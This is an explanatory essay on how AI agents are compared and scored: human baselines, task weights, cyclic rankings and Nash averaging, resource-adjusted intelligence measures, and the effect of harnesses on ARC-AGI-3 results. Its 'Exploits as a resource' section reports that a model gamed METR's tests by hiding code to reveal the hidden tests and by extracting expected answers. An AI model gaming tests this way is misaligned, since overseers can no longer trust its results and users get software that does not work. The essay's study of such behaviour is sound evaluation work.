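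Researchers choose very different people as the baseline. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school and who get the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI. This sample is meant to cover the range of human ability while keeping the knowledge adults need in real situations.

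*TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose research experiments, uses a much stronger human baseline. It recruited 24 people with research experience in the area of their task, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Each was paid to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. They had the same time and computing budgets as the AI systems and the same model to write their code, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two people attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

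Using the best attempt as the baseline makes it depend on how many people try. If attempts follow a normal distribution, the best of two is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of four is 1.03 above it. A task that more people attempt therefore has a harder baseline, even if the people are equally good. The best attempts may also come from different people on different tasks, so there may be no single expert who can match the baseline on every task.

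The ARC-AGI-3 formula is particularly sensitive to the choice of human baseline because it squares the ratio of human to agent actions. If the baseline for a level were 10% lower, any agent below the scoring limit would lose 19% of its score on that level.

Changing the baseline can change whether an AI counts as "above human level" even when the ranking of the AIs stays the same. A model that beats most school leavers may score well below the better of two specialists, and a headline about human performance could refer to either comparison. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, developers should report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they had and how their test differed from the AI's. Developers with no human baseline should explain why one wasn't appropriate or feasible.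 This information lets readers see what "human" means in a given score, though it doesn't settle which people a tester should choose.

Leaving out a task reduces its weight to zero. Without the auction, X averages 0.55 and overtakes Z, which averages 0.50. Y keeps the highest average whichever task the tester drops. X's lead in total bits is much less stable, because without the maze X comes last with 2 bits, behind Y with 6 and Z with 4.

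### What no choice of weights can reverse

Y scores higher than Z in the maze, the auction and the foraging task, so no positive weights can put Z ahead. Decision theorists say that Y dominates Z. The difference between their weighted averages is 0.3 times the weight of the maze plus 0.1 times the combined weight of the other two, which is positive whenever the weights are.

This conclusion also holds whatever the baseline is. Any outcome at least as good as Y's is also at least as good as Z's, so the baseline can't be more likely to match Y than to match Z, and Y never gets fewer bits than Z. The generalised means and the votes in earlier sections give the same result, because they can't rank an agent lower for doing better everywhere either.

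However, dominance holds only for the environments in the comparison. Z beats Y in 80% of their head-to-head games. If the tester adds that game as a fourth environment, neither agent dominates the other, and the weights matter again. Dominance also becomes rarer as a suite grows, because a single unlucky result among 50 tasks is enough to break it.

Leike and Hutter proved that no policy dominates any other across all computable environments. If two policies ever act differently in a way that affects their rewards, some environment leads both agents to the first point where they do, then gives a reward of 1 forever after one policy's action and 0 forever after the other's. A second environment does the reverse. Both environments need only finitely many states, so excluding complicated environments doesn't help. We can therefore say that one agent is better in every environment only if we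 limit which environments we include.

The weights do matter when comparing X and Y, but a tester can report how much. Y leads on 34/35 of all possible weightings of the three tasks, or 97%, if we treat every weighting as equally likely, which is itself a choice of weights. It is more informative to report where the order changes. Y stays ahead as long as the maze counts less than ten times as much as either of the other tasks, and people who disagree about the exact weights may well agree that it does. In universal intelligence, however, a difference of only 3.3 bits in program length changes an environment's weight by a factor of ten.

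## Whether agents can be placed on a single scale

In the two-player game, the fitted ratings are +47 for Z, 0 for X and −47 for Y. According to these ratings, Z should beat X 57% of the time and X should beat Y equally often, but each wins only 40% of those games. The ratings therefore give the wrong favourite in two of the three pairs. More games wouldn't fix this, because the agents form a cycle: X tends to beat Z, Z tends to beat Y and Y tends to beat X.

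A cycle also makes the ranking depend on how many copies of each agent take part. Suppose someone enters extra copies of X, which win half their games against one another, and every pair still meets equally often. The win rates are then:

| Copies of X | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| 2 | 50% | 47% | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 50% | 52% | 48% |

Adding copies of X helps Y, which tends to beat X, and Z does worse because it tends to lose to X. All the agents tie when there are three copies, and Y leads when there are four. A company could unintentionally cause this effect by entering several versions of one model in a public contest.

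Fitted ratings have the same weakness. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90% of the time, so all three have the same Elo rating. Adding a second copy of C raises B's rating by 63 points and lowers A's by 63. If the Elo model described the results exactly, copies would not change the ratings. Copies of a task can similarly distort an average, as the extra mazes did in earlier sections.

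### Separating the ranking from the cycle

Balduzzi and colleagues split the results into a transitive part, which a single rating per agent can explain, and a cyclic part, which it can't. They work with the logarithm of the odds of winning, which we can express in Elo points. A 60% win rate is a lead of about 70 points, and 80% is about 241.

An agent's rating is its average lead over all the agents, counting a lead of zero over itself. X leads Z by 70 points and trails Y by 70, so its rating is 0. Z leads Y by 241 and trails X by 70, which gives it a rating of 57, and Y's is −57. (The earlier figures of +47 and −47 come from matching the total number of wins instead of averaging the leads.)

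The cyclic part is what remains after we subtract the leads that these ratings predict. Each agent does 127 points better than predicted against the one it tends to beat. X should trail Z by 57 points but leads by 70, Y should trail X by 57 but leads by 70, and Z should lead Y by 114 but leads by 241. If we square the leads and add them up, the ratings account for only 28% of the total and the cycle for 72%.

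A tester who wants to predict results can keep the cyclic part. Balduzzi and colleagues' multidimensional Elo gives each agent a rating r and, in its simplest form, two further numbers, c and d. Agent i's predicted lead over agent j is

r_i − r_j + c_i d_j − d_i c_j.

With the last two terms, the model can predict that i will usually beat j, j will usually beat k and k will usually beat i. Balduzzi and colleagues tested this extended version of Elo on eight Go programs, seven of them versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo. A version that used a value network (which judges positions) beat a version that used a policy network (which suggests moves) in 70% of games. The second version beat another program, Zen, in every game, and Zen beat the first in 60% of games. Ordinary Elo predicted the wrong favourite in two of these three pairs, while the extended version predicted all three correctly. Adding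 parameters nearly always improves the fit to existing data, so this result is stronger evidence that the cycle existed than that the method would predict new games well.

Three numbers per agent still don't make a ranking. If we rank by r alone, we are again using a uniform average over whichever opponents happen to be present.

### Rating agents against an unbeatable mixture

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging to get a ranking that copies of an agent can't distort. The method uses the agents' results to set the weight of each opponent. It is based on a second game, in which two players each choose an agent to represent them, either directly or at random with any probabilities they like. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own probabilities. Because the rules are the same for both players and one's gain is the other's loss, there is always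 a mixture of agents that no other choice beats on average.

If one agent tends to beat all the others, the mixture consists of that agent alone. In a cycle of three, each agent's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Z wins 30 percentage points more than half its games against Y, while the margins in the other two pairs are 10 points. The mixture is therefore 60% X, 20% Y and 20% Z. (Balduzzi and colleagues use log odds as the payoff instead of win rates, which would give 63%, 18% and 18%.)

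Each agent's rating is its expected result against this mixture. For Y, that is

0.6 × 60% + 0.2 × 50% + 0.2 × 20% = 50%.

X and Z also get 50%, so all three agents tie. The pool with three copies of X has exactly this mixture, which is why its win rates in the table are equal.

Some games have several equilibria, so Balduzzi and colleagues choose the one with the greatest entropy, which is unique and spreads the probability as evenly as possible. If X appears twice, the two copies split the 60% equally and no agent's rating changes. A tester can therefore include every available agent without duplicates distorting the ranking. When there is no cyclic part, an agent's rating is its result against the best agent.

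Nash averaging also gives a sensible answer in some cases where Elo fails even though the agents don't form a cycle. Suppose A beats both B and C 51% of the time, while B beats C 99% of the time. A is the favourite against everyone, but B wins 74% of its games overall and A only 51%, so B gets the higher Elo rating, whereas Nash averaging puts A first. The agents have a consistent order, but the rating gaps implied by their win rates don't add up as Elo requires. The title of a 2023 paper on Elo's limitations by Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, cited by Marris and colleagues, calls real-world games "transitive, not additive".

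### A second look at superhuman Atari play

A test suite can be treated as a game in which one player chooses an agent and the other chooses a task, trying to make the agent's score as low as possible. Balduzzi and colleagues applied this to published results for 20 agents, including a human, on 54 Atari games. Scores for each Atari game ran from 0 to 1.

The human tied for first place with the best programs. Balduzzi and colleagues inferred that no program had yet outperformed humans on the suite as a whole. They thought programs had looked superhuman because the suite contained too many games that suited them and too few that tested specifically human skills.

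That inference is stronger than the result supports. All agents played with positive probability in an equilibrium must get the same score, since otherwise the player would drop the worse ones. The tie therefore shows that the human was valuable on some games where the programs were weak, not that the programs and the human were equally good overall. Balduzzi and colleagues also used an ordinary equilibrium solver here, which may not find the maximum-entropy equilibrium.

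The result also depended on the programs available in 2018. Marris and colleagues later collected Atari results for a different set of 20 agents, including newer programs such as Agent57 and MuZero. The human came 18th by the plain average. The researchers' own clone-proof method, which gives no extra weight to duplicates or easy games, still placed the human much higher, at seventh, but no longer tied for first.

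### What an equilibrium leaves out

The tie between X, Y and Z is reasonable if an opponent can choose which agent to send against us. If we always rely on one of them, the opponent will send the one that beats it (Y against X, Z against Y, X against Z). The tie isn't much use to someone who has to pick one agent for a tournament with a known field. They should pick the agent that wins most often against that field, even if copies make up much of it.

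Small changes in the results can also move the ratings a lot. Suppose Y's win rate against X falls from 60% to just above 50%. The mixture moves towards 75% X and 25% Y, and all three agents still tie. If the rate then drops just below 50%, X becomes the favourite against both other agents and the mixture becomes X alone. Z's rating falls from 50% to 40%, although none of Z's results have changed. Reliably distinguishing a win rate of 49.9% from one of 50.1% would take about a million games between X and Y.

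Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge this instability. They prove that small errors in the data make the chosen mixture only slightly beatable, but they don't prove that the ratings stay almost unchanged. A smoother approximation to the equilibrium exists, but copies can distort it again.

In test suites, the problem comes from the opponent's choice of task. In the running example, the opponent always chooses foraging, because the best available agent does worse there than in the maze or the auction. The ratings are then just the foraging scores, 0.60 for Y, 0.50 for Z and 0.20 for X. The Atari game Skiing dominated Lanctot and colleagues' raw scores for the same reason. A task can be the hardest because it demands an important skill, or because it is broken and no agent can do it.

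Balduzzi and colleagues call Nash "a harsh master" and admit that a tester may have good reason to disagree with its weights. For example, a hospital that mostly needs help with routine letters doesn't want an agent's rating to depend entirely on rare diagnoses.

### Games with more players or shared interests

Nash averaging works for two players with opposed interests. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) gives two reasons why such methods don't extend to games in general: other games can have many separate equilibria that give the agents different payoffs, and finding even one can take an impractical amount of computing. The methods don't cover a negotiation, for example, because both sides can gain from a good deal.

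Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, replaced the equilibrium with a model of evolution. In the simplest version, everyone in a population uses the same agent until one member switches to another at random. Members then copy one another and prefer to copy those with higher payoffs, so the newcomer's agent eventually takes over or dies out. If the population has m members and the newcomer's payoff is higher by Δ, its chance of taking over is

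(1 − e^(−αΔ)) / (1 − e^(−mαΔ)),

where α is how strongly payoffs influence copying. If Δ is zero, the chance is 1/m. The tester works out these chances for every possible switch, then calculates the share of time that the population would spend with each agent in the long run. This share is the agent's score. Games with several roles use a separate population for each.

In the example, with win rates as payoffs, a population of 50 and α = 0.1, the population spends 45% of its time with Z, 37% with X and 18% with Y. These scores preserve the order of the win rates, but only because α is low. Omidshafiei and colleagues recommend increasing α until the ranking stops changing. As α grows, even a slight advantage becomes enough for one agent to replace another, so the population goes round the cycle and spends a third of its time with each agent, the same tie as in Nash averaging.

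Marris and colleagues point out that duplicating an agent can change the ranking α-Rank produces. If X is entered twice and α is very high, the population spends 40% of its time on Y and 20% each on Z and the two copies of X, so the duplication alone puts Y first. This happens because either copy of X can replace Z, which makes the population leave Z twice as quickly.

Marris and colleagues' deviation ratings are meant to protect against copies and handle any number of players. They use a looser kind of equilibrium, in which a mediator draws a combination of choices, one for each player, from a known probability distribution. Each player decides beforehand whether to follow the mediator or commit to one fixed choice. The distribution is an equilibrium if no player can expect to gain by committing.

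Nash equilibria are a special case, in which the players' choices are independent. Dropping that condition makes the problem much easier, because a computer can solve it with linear programming, a standard method that stays practical for large problems. An agent's rating is what a player would expect to gain by always choosing that agent instead of following the mediator:

r(a′) = Σ_a σ(a) [G(a′, others) − G(a)].

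Here σ(a) is the probability of combination a, G is the player's payoff, and a′ is the agent we are rating. Because σ is an equilibrium, no rating can be above zero.

Many distributions qualify, so the method picks the one that makes the largest of these gains as small as possible. It fixes the ratings of the agents that reach this limit, then repeats this for the rest until every agent has a rating. Marris and colleagues prove that the ratings always exist, are unique and don't change when someone adds a copy of an agent or an agent that plays a random mixture of the existing ones. An agent that does at least as well as another in every situation never gets a lower rating. In two-player games with opposed interests, the ratings match those from Nash averaging apart from a constant, so X, Y and Z tie here too.

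The method also avoids concentrating on tasks that every model fails. Marris and colleagues have two players each choose a model and a third choose a task. Each model player gets its model's score minus the other's, and the task player gets the size of the difference. The task player therefore favors tasks that separate the models, and it gets nothing for choosing one that they all fail.

Marris and colleagues tried deviation ratings on August 2024 results from LiveBench, a set of 18 kinds of task for language models. Elo and plain averages gave almost identical ratings, but the deviation ratings put four models level at the top. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was particularly good at a programming task, Gemini 1.5 Pro at summarising, GPT-4o at a word-grouping puzzle called Connections, and Llama 3.1 405B at a task labelled only "other". Marris and colleagues think this tie matches how people read such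 data, since choosing between models with different strengths requires further assumptions about what matters. All four models are now far from the frontier, so the result is more useful for judging the method than for choosing a model.

Rating methods are hard to compare, because proving that a method has desirable properties doesn't show that its ratings are useful. Marris and colleagues tried to compare them by simulating a simple development process. They started with eight random policies for each player in a game and repeatedly replaced the lowest-rated quarter with new random ones. They then measured how much a player could gain in the full game by deviating from an equilibrium over the surviving policies. Both plain averages and deviation ratings reduced this gain in a three-player version of a small poker game, but only deviation ratings reduced it in Sheriff, a bargaining game.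 Two small games are too little evidence to establish which method is better in general, but this test is fairer than asking whether the rankings look right.

### How common cycles are

All of this matters much less if real agents rarely form cycles. Proving that cycles exist is easy. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) shows that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. In these strategies, both players first place stones on their own half of the board in an order that encodes an identification number. Each player then looks up which of the two numbers is supposed to win, and the player with the other number loses on purpose.

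Nobody plays Go like that, so the proof doesn't help us judge how often cycles affect real comparisons. Czarnecki and colleagues think the frequency depends on how strong the players are. There are few ways to play almost perfectly and few ways to lose to everyone, but many ways to be mediocre. If we stack strategies by strength and set each layer's width by the variety of cycles within it, the stack should look like a spinning top, wide in the middle and narrow at both ends.

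To test this, Czarnecki and colleagues built about 1,000 agents for each of eight board games, most played on tiny boards, such as 3-by-3 Go. The agents were search programs that looked different distances ahead, and some were programmed to try to lose. For a ninth game, StarCraft II, they used 900 agents from the training of DeepMind's AlphaStar.

"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" sorts the agents in a game into layers. It finds a mixture of agents that no agent can beat on average, puts every agent used in that mixture in the top layer, and repeats the process with the remaining agents until none are left. In nine games, the layers were widest at middling strength. The top layer in 3 by 3 Go was small but still contained more than one strategy. In Blotto, a game about dividing troops between battlefields, the layers instead kept getting wider towards the top. So layers don't have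 to narrow as agents get stronger, and an auction or a cyber contest could resemble Blotto more than chess.

Czarnecki and colleagues' choice of agents may have helped produce the shape. They tried to cover the possible strategies evenly but couldn't guarantee that they had. They also warn that the StarCraft result describes AlphaStar's training rather than the game itself, because AlphaStar trained new agents to beat old ones without training the old ones to defend against them.

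Results between human players are therefore a useful check. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the same shape in games from two online chess sites, with layers that never held many more than 50 strategies. *JiangJun* (2023) also found it in over 10,000 online games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess. Most three-way cycles in those games involved players who won between 40% and 60% of their games.

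Some of these cycles may be due to luck. If three equally good players each play the others once and there are no draws, the chance of a cycle is one in four. Luck also matters most in close matches, and players in the middle have many opponents of similar strength. Even so, the studies agree that a single scale works better for comparing a beginner with a master than for comparing two average players.

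A single scale can fail even for the very best agents, as results in Go show. Researchers trained attacking programs against KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. The attackers regularly beat KataGo by causing it to blunder, yet they lose to amateurs, whom KataGo beats easily. Later defences stopped known forms of the attack, but newly trained attackers could still win.

This is consistent with the spinning top, whose narrow tip describes only near-perfect play. KataGo is better than every human, but an attacker can regularly beat it, so it is still far from perfect. Nobody would have discovered this from its rating, which came from games against opponents who were trying to play well and not looking for a particular weakness.

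The case also shows how much the right measure depends on its purpose. If the amateur beats the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the amateur in nearly all their games, Nash averaging rates the three as equals. That rating is absurd for someone who wants a strong Go teacher, but a fair warning for someone who plans to rely on a program that others have an incentive to defeat.

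### One factor behind many tests

A test suite can't contain a cycle in this sense, because the scores on each task put the agents in order. But one number per agent may still not be enough. Balduzzi and colleagues apply their split here too, predicting each score from the agent's average skill and the task's average difficulty. The remainder is how far the agent's score on a particular task falls above or below that prediction.

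In the example, X averages 0.40 and the maze is fairly easy, so its predicted score there is 0.59, but its actual score is 0.90. In the auction, its predicted score is 0.32 and its actual score is 0.10. Once we allow for the difficulty of each task, the agents' averages account for only 36% of the variation between their scores.

One can look for a better single number with factor analysis, a method from the study of human intelligence that weights some tasks more than others. Principal component analysis, a related method, finds the number that accounts for as much of the variation as possible. For X, Y and Z, that number accounts for 86% of the variation, which sounds like strong evidence of a general ability.

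But this number rises with an agent's auction and foraging scores and falls with its maze score, so it mostly distinguishes X, the maze specialist, from the other two. A high percentage shows only that one number summarises the data well. For that number to represent general ability, agents with a higher value should also tend to do better on every task, or nearly every one.

The percentage of variation in scores that general ability explains also depends on which agents are compared. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent's score on each task is the sum of its general ability and an independent strength on that task, and that these task-specific strengths have a standard deviation of 1. If the comparison includes both old and new models, so that general ability has a standard deviation of 3, general ability explains 90% of the variation in each task. If the comparison includes only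 leading models and that standard deviation falls to 0.5, general ability explains 20% of the variation in the same tasks.

Ho and colleagues could place many generations of language models on one scale because newer models tend to be better at most things. But Epoch AI described a second dimension in benchmark scores in 2025, and on LiveBench, four leading models released within a few months of one another each had a different strength. A single scale is therefore quite reliable for showing that a new model is more capable than one from several years earlier. Most people use it to choose between current leading models, and it is much less reliable for that.

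## Whether resources, preparation and supporting software count

X's score of 0.90 in the maze might be partly due to a faster computer, a month of practice on mazes or a separate program that draws maps. On one view, a measure of competence should record what an agent achieves with everything it has, while on the other it should record how well the agent uses what it was given. The two views can rank the same agents in opposite orders.

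### Exhaustive search and the idiot king

In the comments on *How to measure optimisation power*, one critic objected that Yudkowsky's formula uses only a preference ordering and an outcome, not how long the outcome took. Exhaustive search, which tries every option and keeps the best, therefore gets the highest possible score, although it is about as unintelligent as a method can be. Another commenter replied that the formula includes time indirectly, because it only counts what the agent achieves. For example, if someone is going to smash an AI unless it produces something within a year, and its search takes longer, the AI scores zero.

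The critic answered that exhaustive search would score differently given ten minutes than given ten years, so the measure wasn't well defined. The reply was that a score belongs to a whole system, meaning the agent with its code, its hardware and the power available to it. This makes the measure well defined, but we can no longer use the score to tell which of two algorithms is better.

Armstrong accepted that counting resources can rank a worse program above a better one, just as it ranks his idiot king above his brilliant peasant. He considered a naive search program spread across the internet to have more optimisation power than a much better program running on Colossus, the British codebreaking computer of the Second World War. Ranking the king above the peasant is right when comparing how much each can do, but it is the wrong way to choose an adviser.

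One of his readers suggested taking the expected result over a range of starting positions, since a bad decision, such as buying a lottery ticket, can turn out well by luck. Suppose the idiot king gets 10 bits and would get 1 as a peasant, while the brilliant peasant gets 6 and would get 14 as king. The idiot leads by 10 to 6 in their actual positions, but averaged over both positions, the idiot gets 5.5 and the brilliant peasant gets 10. This method works for thrones and computers, which can be given to another agent. It is harder to apply to what an agent has learned, because removing that would leave a different agent.

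### Dividing by resources

In 2008, Yudkowsky kept optimisation power as a measure of results and defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". "Efficient" accounts for the resources used, and "cross-domain" excludes specialists such as bees, which build hives, and beavers, which build dams. A human who has watched both can build a dam with a honeycomb structure.

The phrase leaves undefined which domains count, how much each counts, and how to trade off time against memory, energy or money. Even with a single resource, dividing bits by the amount used gives strange results. A program that draws policies at random and keeps the best will average about 11 bits after a thousand tries and about 21 after a million. Measured in bits per try, the longer run is about 500 times less efficient, though the program is the same. A single random try yields 1.44 bits on average, so the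 most efficient method by this measure is to try once and stop.

Each extra bit of blind search doubles the number of tries. Kosoy's measure therefore uses the logarithm of computing time. Another option is to fix the resources in advance and compare only the results.

### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian took the second approach in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). They begin with a chess program that would always find the right move but might take 10^50 times too long. It isn't a perfect player, because it doesn't account for the clock and loses on time.

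Their alternative starts from a machine M, the programs that M can run, and a set of environments E with a probability for each. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program on that machine can expect a better result:

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that run on M.

V(l, M, E) is the expected utility of running program l on machine M in the environments E. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold 2^(2^26) different programs. Most of them don't play legal chess, but at least one has the best expected result against grandmasters under tournament rules. Any such program is bounded-optimal, even if nobody knows which one it is.

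Russell and Subramanian work out the best program for some simpler tasks, such as reading the address on an envelope and sending it to the right bin before the next one arrives. In one example, a machine can use three decision procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. With a fixed deadline of six seconds, the best program runs the second procedure. If the deadline is instead equally likely to fall at any time in the next ten seconds, the second procedure has a 50% chance of finishing in time, so running it is worth 0.25, while running the third is worth 0.21. On a machine twice as fast, these values rise to 0.375 and 0.455, which makes the third procedure the better choice.

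Both views of competence fit into this notation. V(l, M, E) measures what the whole system achieves, so it goes up with a faster M. We can compare two programs by running them on the same M, without knowing the best possible program. If the agents run on different machines and we want to say which comes closer to its potential, we need to know the best possible program for each machine.

### An agent that the environment runs

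Bounded optimality takes the machine as given, but real agents can acquire better computers, and other people can switch them off. Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, proposed a measure in 2012 that allows for both. They first combine bounded optimality with universal intelligence, so that the agent faces a universal mixture of environments but has a fixed number of computing steps per interaction and a fixed amount of memory. Then they move the agent's program and memory into the environment and let the environment run the program. The value of an agent becomes

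V(π_<t) = Σ ρ(π_t | π_<t) [γ_t u(π_1:t) + V(π_1:t)].

Here π_t is the complete state of the agent at time t, including its program, and the sum runs over all its possible states. The environment produces each state with probability ρ, given the earlier states. The history so far has utility u, and γ_t is the weight given to time t. The formula has no separate term for the agent's actions because the environment computes those too.

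The limit on computing steps is gone because the environment now determines how much computing the agent gets. The only remaining limit is on the length of the initial program, which Orseau and Ring describe as the number of bits programmers are ready to use for it.

They illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules. The agent starts as a small square of cells and earns a reward of 1 for each step that a certain pattern, its "heart", survives. Patterns that drift in from outside can destroy the heart, so the agent may have to learn about its surroundings and defend itself. Any defences or extra computing power it builds count in its favour because they help the heart survive.

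This is a sensible way to treat resources that an agent acquires for itself, but it doesn't help with resources the agent had from the start. The idiot king's throne isn't part of his program, so it doesn't add to his bit count, and a fair comparison would still have to start him and the peasant from the same position. The formula also needs a ρ, for which Orseau and Ring would use a universal distribution biased by whatever we know about the world. That choice brings back the dispute over how to weight environments.

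### Skill relative to prior knowledge and experience

A limit on the length of the initial program counts every bit the same, whether it encodes a general method of learning or the answer to one test. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed a measure that separates the two. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. By this definition, a program that plays chess well because its developers built in everything it needed, or because it practised on billions of games, is less intelligent than one that reaches the same level from a few lessons.

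In slightly simplified notation, the measure is

I = average over tasks T of [ω_T θ_T Σ_C p(C) × GD / (P + E)].

θ_T is the level of skill that the system must reach on task T, and ω_T is how much the tester values it. C is a curriculum, a course of training that gets the system to that level, and p(C) is its probability. The other three terms concern information, and each is relative to the length of the shortest program that solves the task:

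- GD, the generalisation difficulty, is how much of that solution neither the training examples nor the system's initial state can explain.
- P, for priors, is how much of it the system already contained at the start.
- E, for experience, is how much relevant information the system took in during training.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two systems reach the same skill in the same task, so a test of skill alone would score them equally. The first had priors of 0.1, experience of 0.3 and a generalisation difficulty of 0.6, so its fraction is 0.6/(0.1 + 0.3), or 1.5. The developers of the second supplied most of the solution, so it had priors of 0.7, experience of 0.1 and a generalisation difficulty of only 0.2. Its fraction is 0.2/(0.7 + 0.1), or 0.25.

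Nobody can compute the measure exactly, because all three terms depend on the lengths of shortest programs, which is also the obstacle to computing universal intelligence. Even a rough estimate requires detailed knowledge of what the system contained at the start and what it learned from. For a language model, the estimate also depends on which moment counts as the start. If it is before the main training, the model contains almost nothing and the training counts as an enormous amount of experience, but if it is before the first move in a new game, whatever the model learned from its training data counts as priors. The measure also leaves out computing power, so a system that thinks for a year about two examples gets the same credit as one that needs a second.

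Chollet's practical substitute was ARC, the series of puzzles that led to ARC-AGI-3. The puzzles are meant to require only basic knowledge that people are born with or acquire very early, so that every test-taker starts with roughly the same priors. ARC-AGI-3 also scores agents by how many actions they take, which ARC Prize treats as a measure of how much experience with an environment they needed. The action count is a crude proxy for E because it excludes whatever the model learned from similar games during training.

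*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a paper written as a dialogue, questions whether everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficiency at acquiring skills, but treats such efficiency as a sign of intelligence. Competence is even less closely tied to that efficiency. Patients want a surgeon who operates well now, and care little how many operations it took her to learn.

### One model, two harnesses

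ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses. It scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the other. Since the model was the same, almost all of the gain came from the supporting software. With the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. With the other, it also keeps its private reasoning between requests, and the software condenses long conversations so that they fit into the model's memory.

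| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, OpenAI's features | Cost, standard harness | Cost, OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

TNW pointed out that Astra scored 34 points higher with OpenAI's features and no reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. In the cases that both harnesses solved, the runs with OpenAI's features also used 49% fewer tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) and were 3.66 times as fast.

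OpenAI had argued for these features before Astra came out. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) examined GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 7.8% in the official test. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and short notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. With both settings changed, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote only a sixth as much. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but it uses the same settings in ChatGPT and in its programming tool Codex, so a customer who wants to know how well those products will work has good reason to prefer the higher figure.

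ARC Prize now reports both results because they measure different things. The standard harness shows how models from different companies compare through the same simple interface, and ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should be able to win the games that way. The provider's harness shows what a model can do with the software its developers built for it. Comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other is misleading. TNW reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with the provider's harness to Sol's 7.8% with the standard one. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

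The identical interface isn't necessarily neutral, since a model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning loses more without it than one trained to take good notes. But if everyone can bring their own harness, they can put much of the solution into the software. The developers of Strands Agents, a kit for building agents, claim 99.95% for Anthropic's Opus 5 with their harness, compared with 30.16% in the official test. The 99.95% is self-reported, and outsiders can normally practise only on the public games, so the harness may suit those games particularly well. If the result holds on the private games, the test can no longer distinguish Opus 5 from Astra once each has good enough software.

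It also matters who wrote the software. In a more elaborate set-up called PRO-LONG, Astra could run code. It wrote its own maze solver, then added programs for combat and for tracking patrols as the game required. Writing useful tools during a task is surely part of an agent's competence. A maze solver that an engineer supplied beforehand is part of the system's competence but is little evidence of the model's. Even though Astra made its own tools, ARC Prize regards the PRO-LONG results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, and notes that the people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

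### Exploits as a resource

Bugs in a test are another resource an agent can use. In June, METR (2026) tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden method instead of solving the task. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted source code that showed the expected answer.

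| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't consider any of the three values a robust measurement. Counting the cheating runs as failures probably understates what Sol can do, because it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Discarding them leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR had to rely on the general trend and on other test results that OpenAI shared to judge whether Sol was far ahead of other models.

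Whether exploits should count towards what a system achieves with everything it has depends on the goal. Sol did very well at passing the tests, but that doesn't help a customer who needs working software. For someone who worries about an AI escaping human control, the ability to find such exploits is worth measuring in its own right. A single time horizon can't serve both purposes, so the choice between 11.3 and 270 hours depends largely on the goal.

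According to METR, prompts and the wording of instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. Two testers could therefore get different horizons even with the same scoring rule. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next round of measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new suite includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of them, models had to design new tests for AI, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. When people judge a task, there is no hidden test program for a model to extract, though the model could still try to mislead the judges.

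### Plotting score against cost

A tester can plot each agent's score against its cost instead of choosing one budget or dividing score by cost. Suppose agent X averages 0.40 at $12 per environment, Y averages 0.70 at $4, and Z averages 0.53 at $1. Y is the best choice for someone with $4 to spend per environment, and Z for someone with less. X is never the best choice, because Y and Z both cost less and score higher on average. Y and Z form what economists call the Pareto frontier, the options that nobody can improve on in one respect without losing in another. Dividing score by cost would rank Z first and hide Y's higher score.

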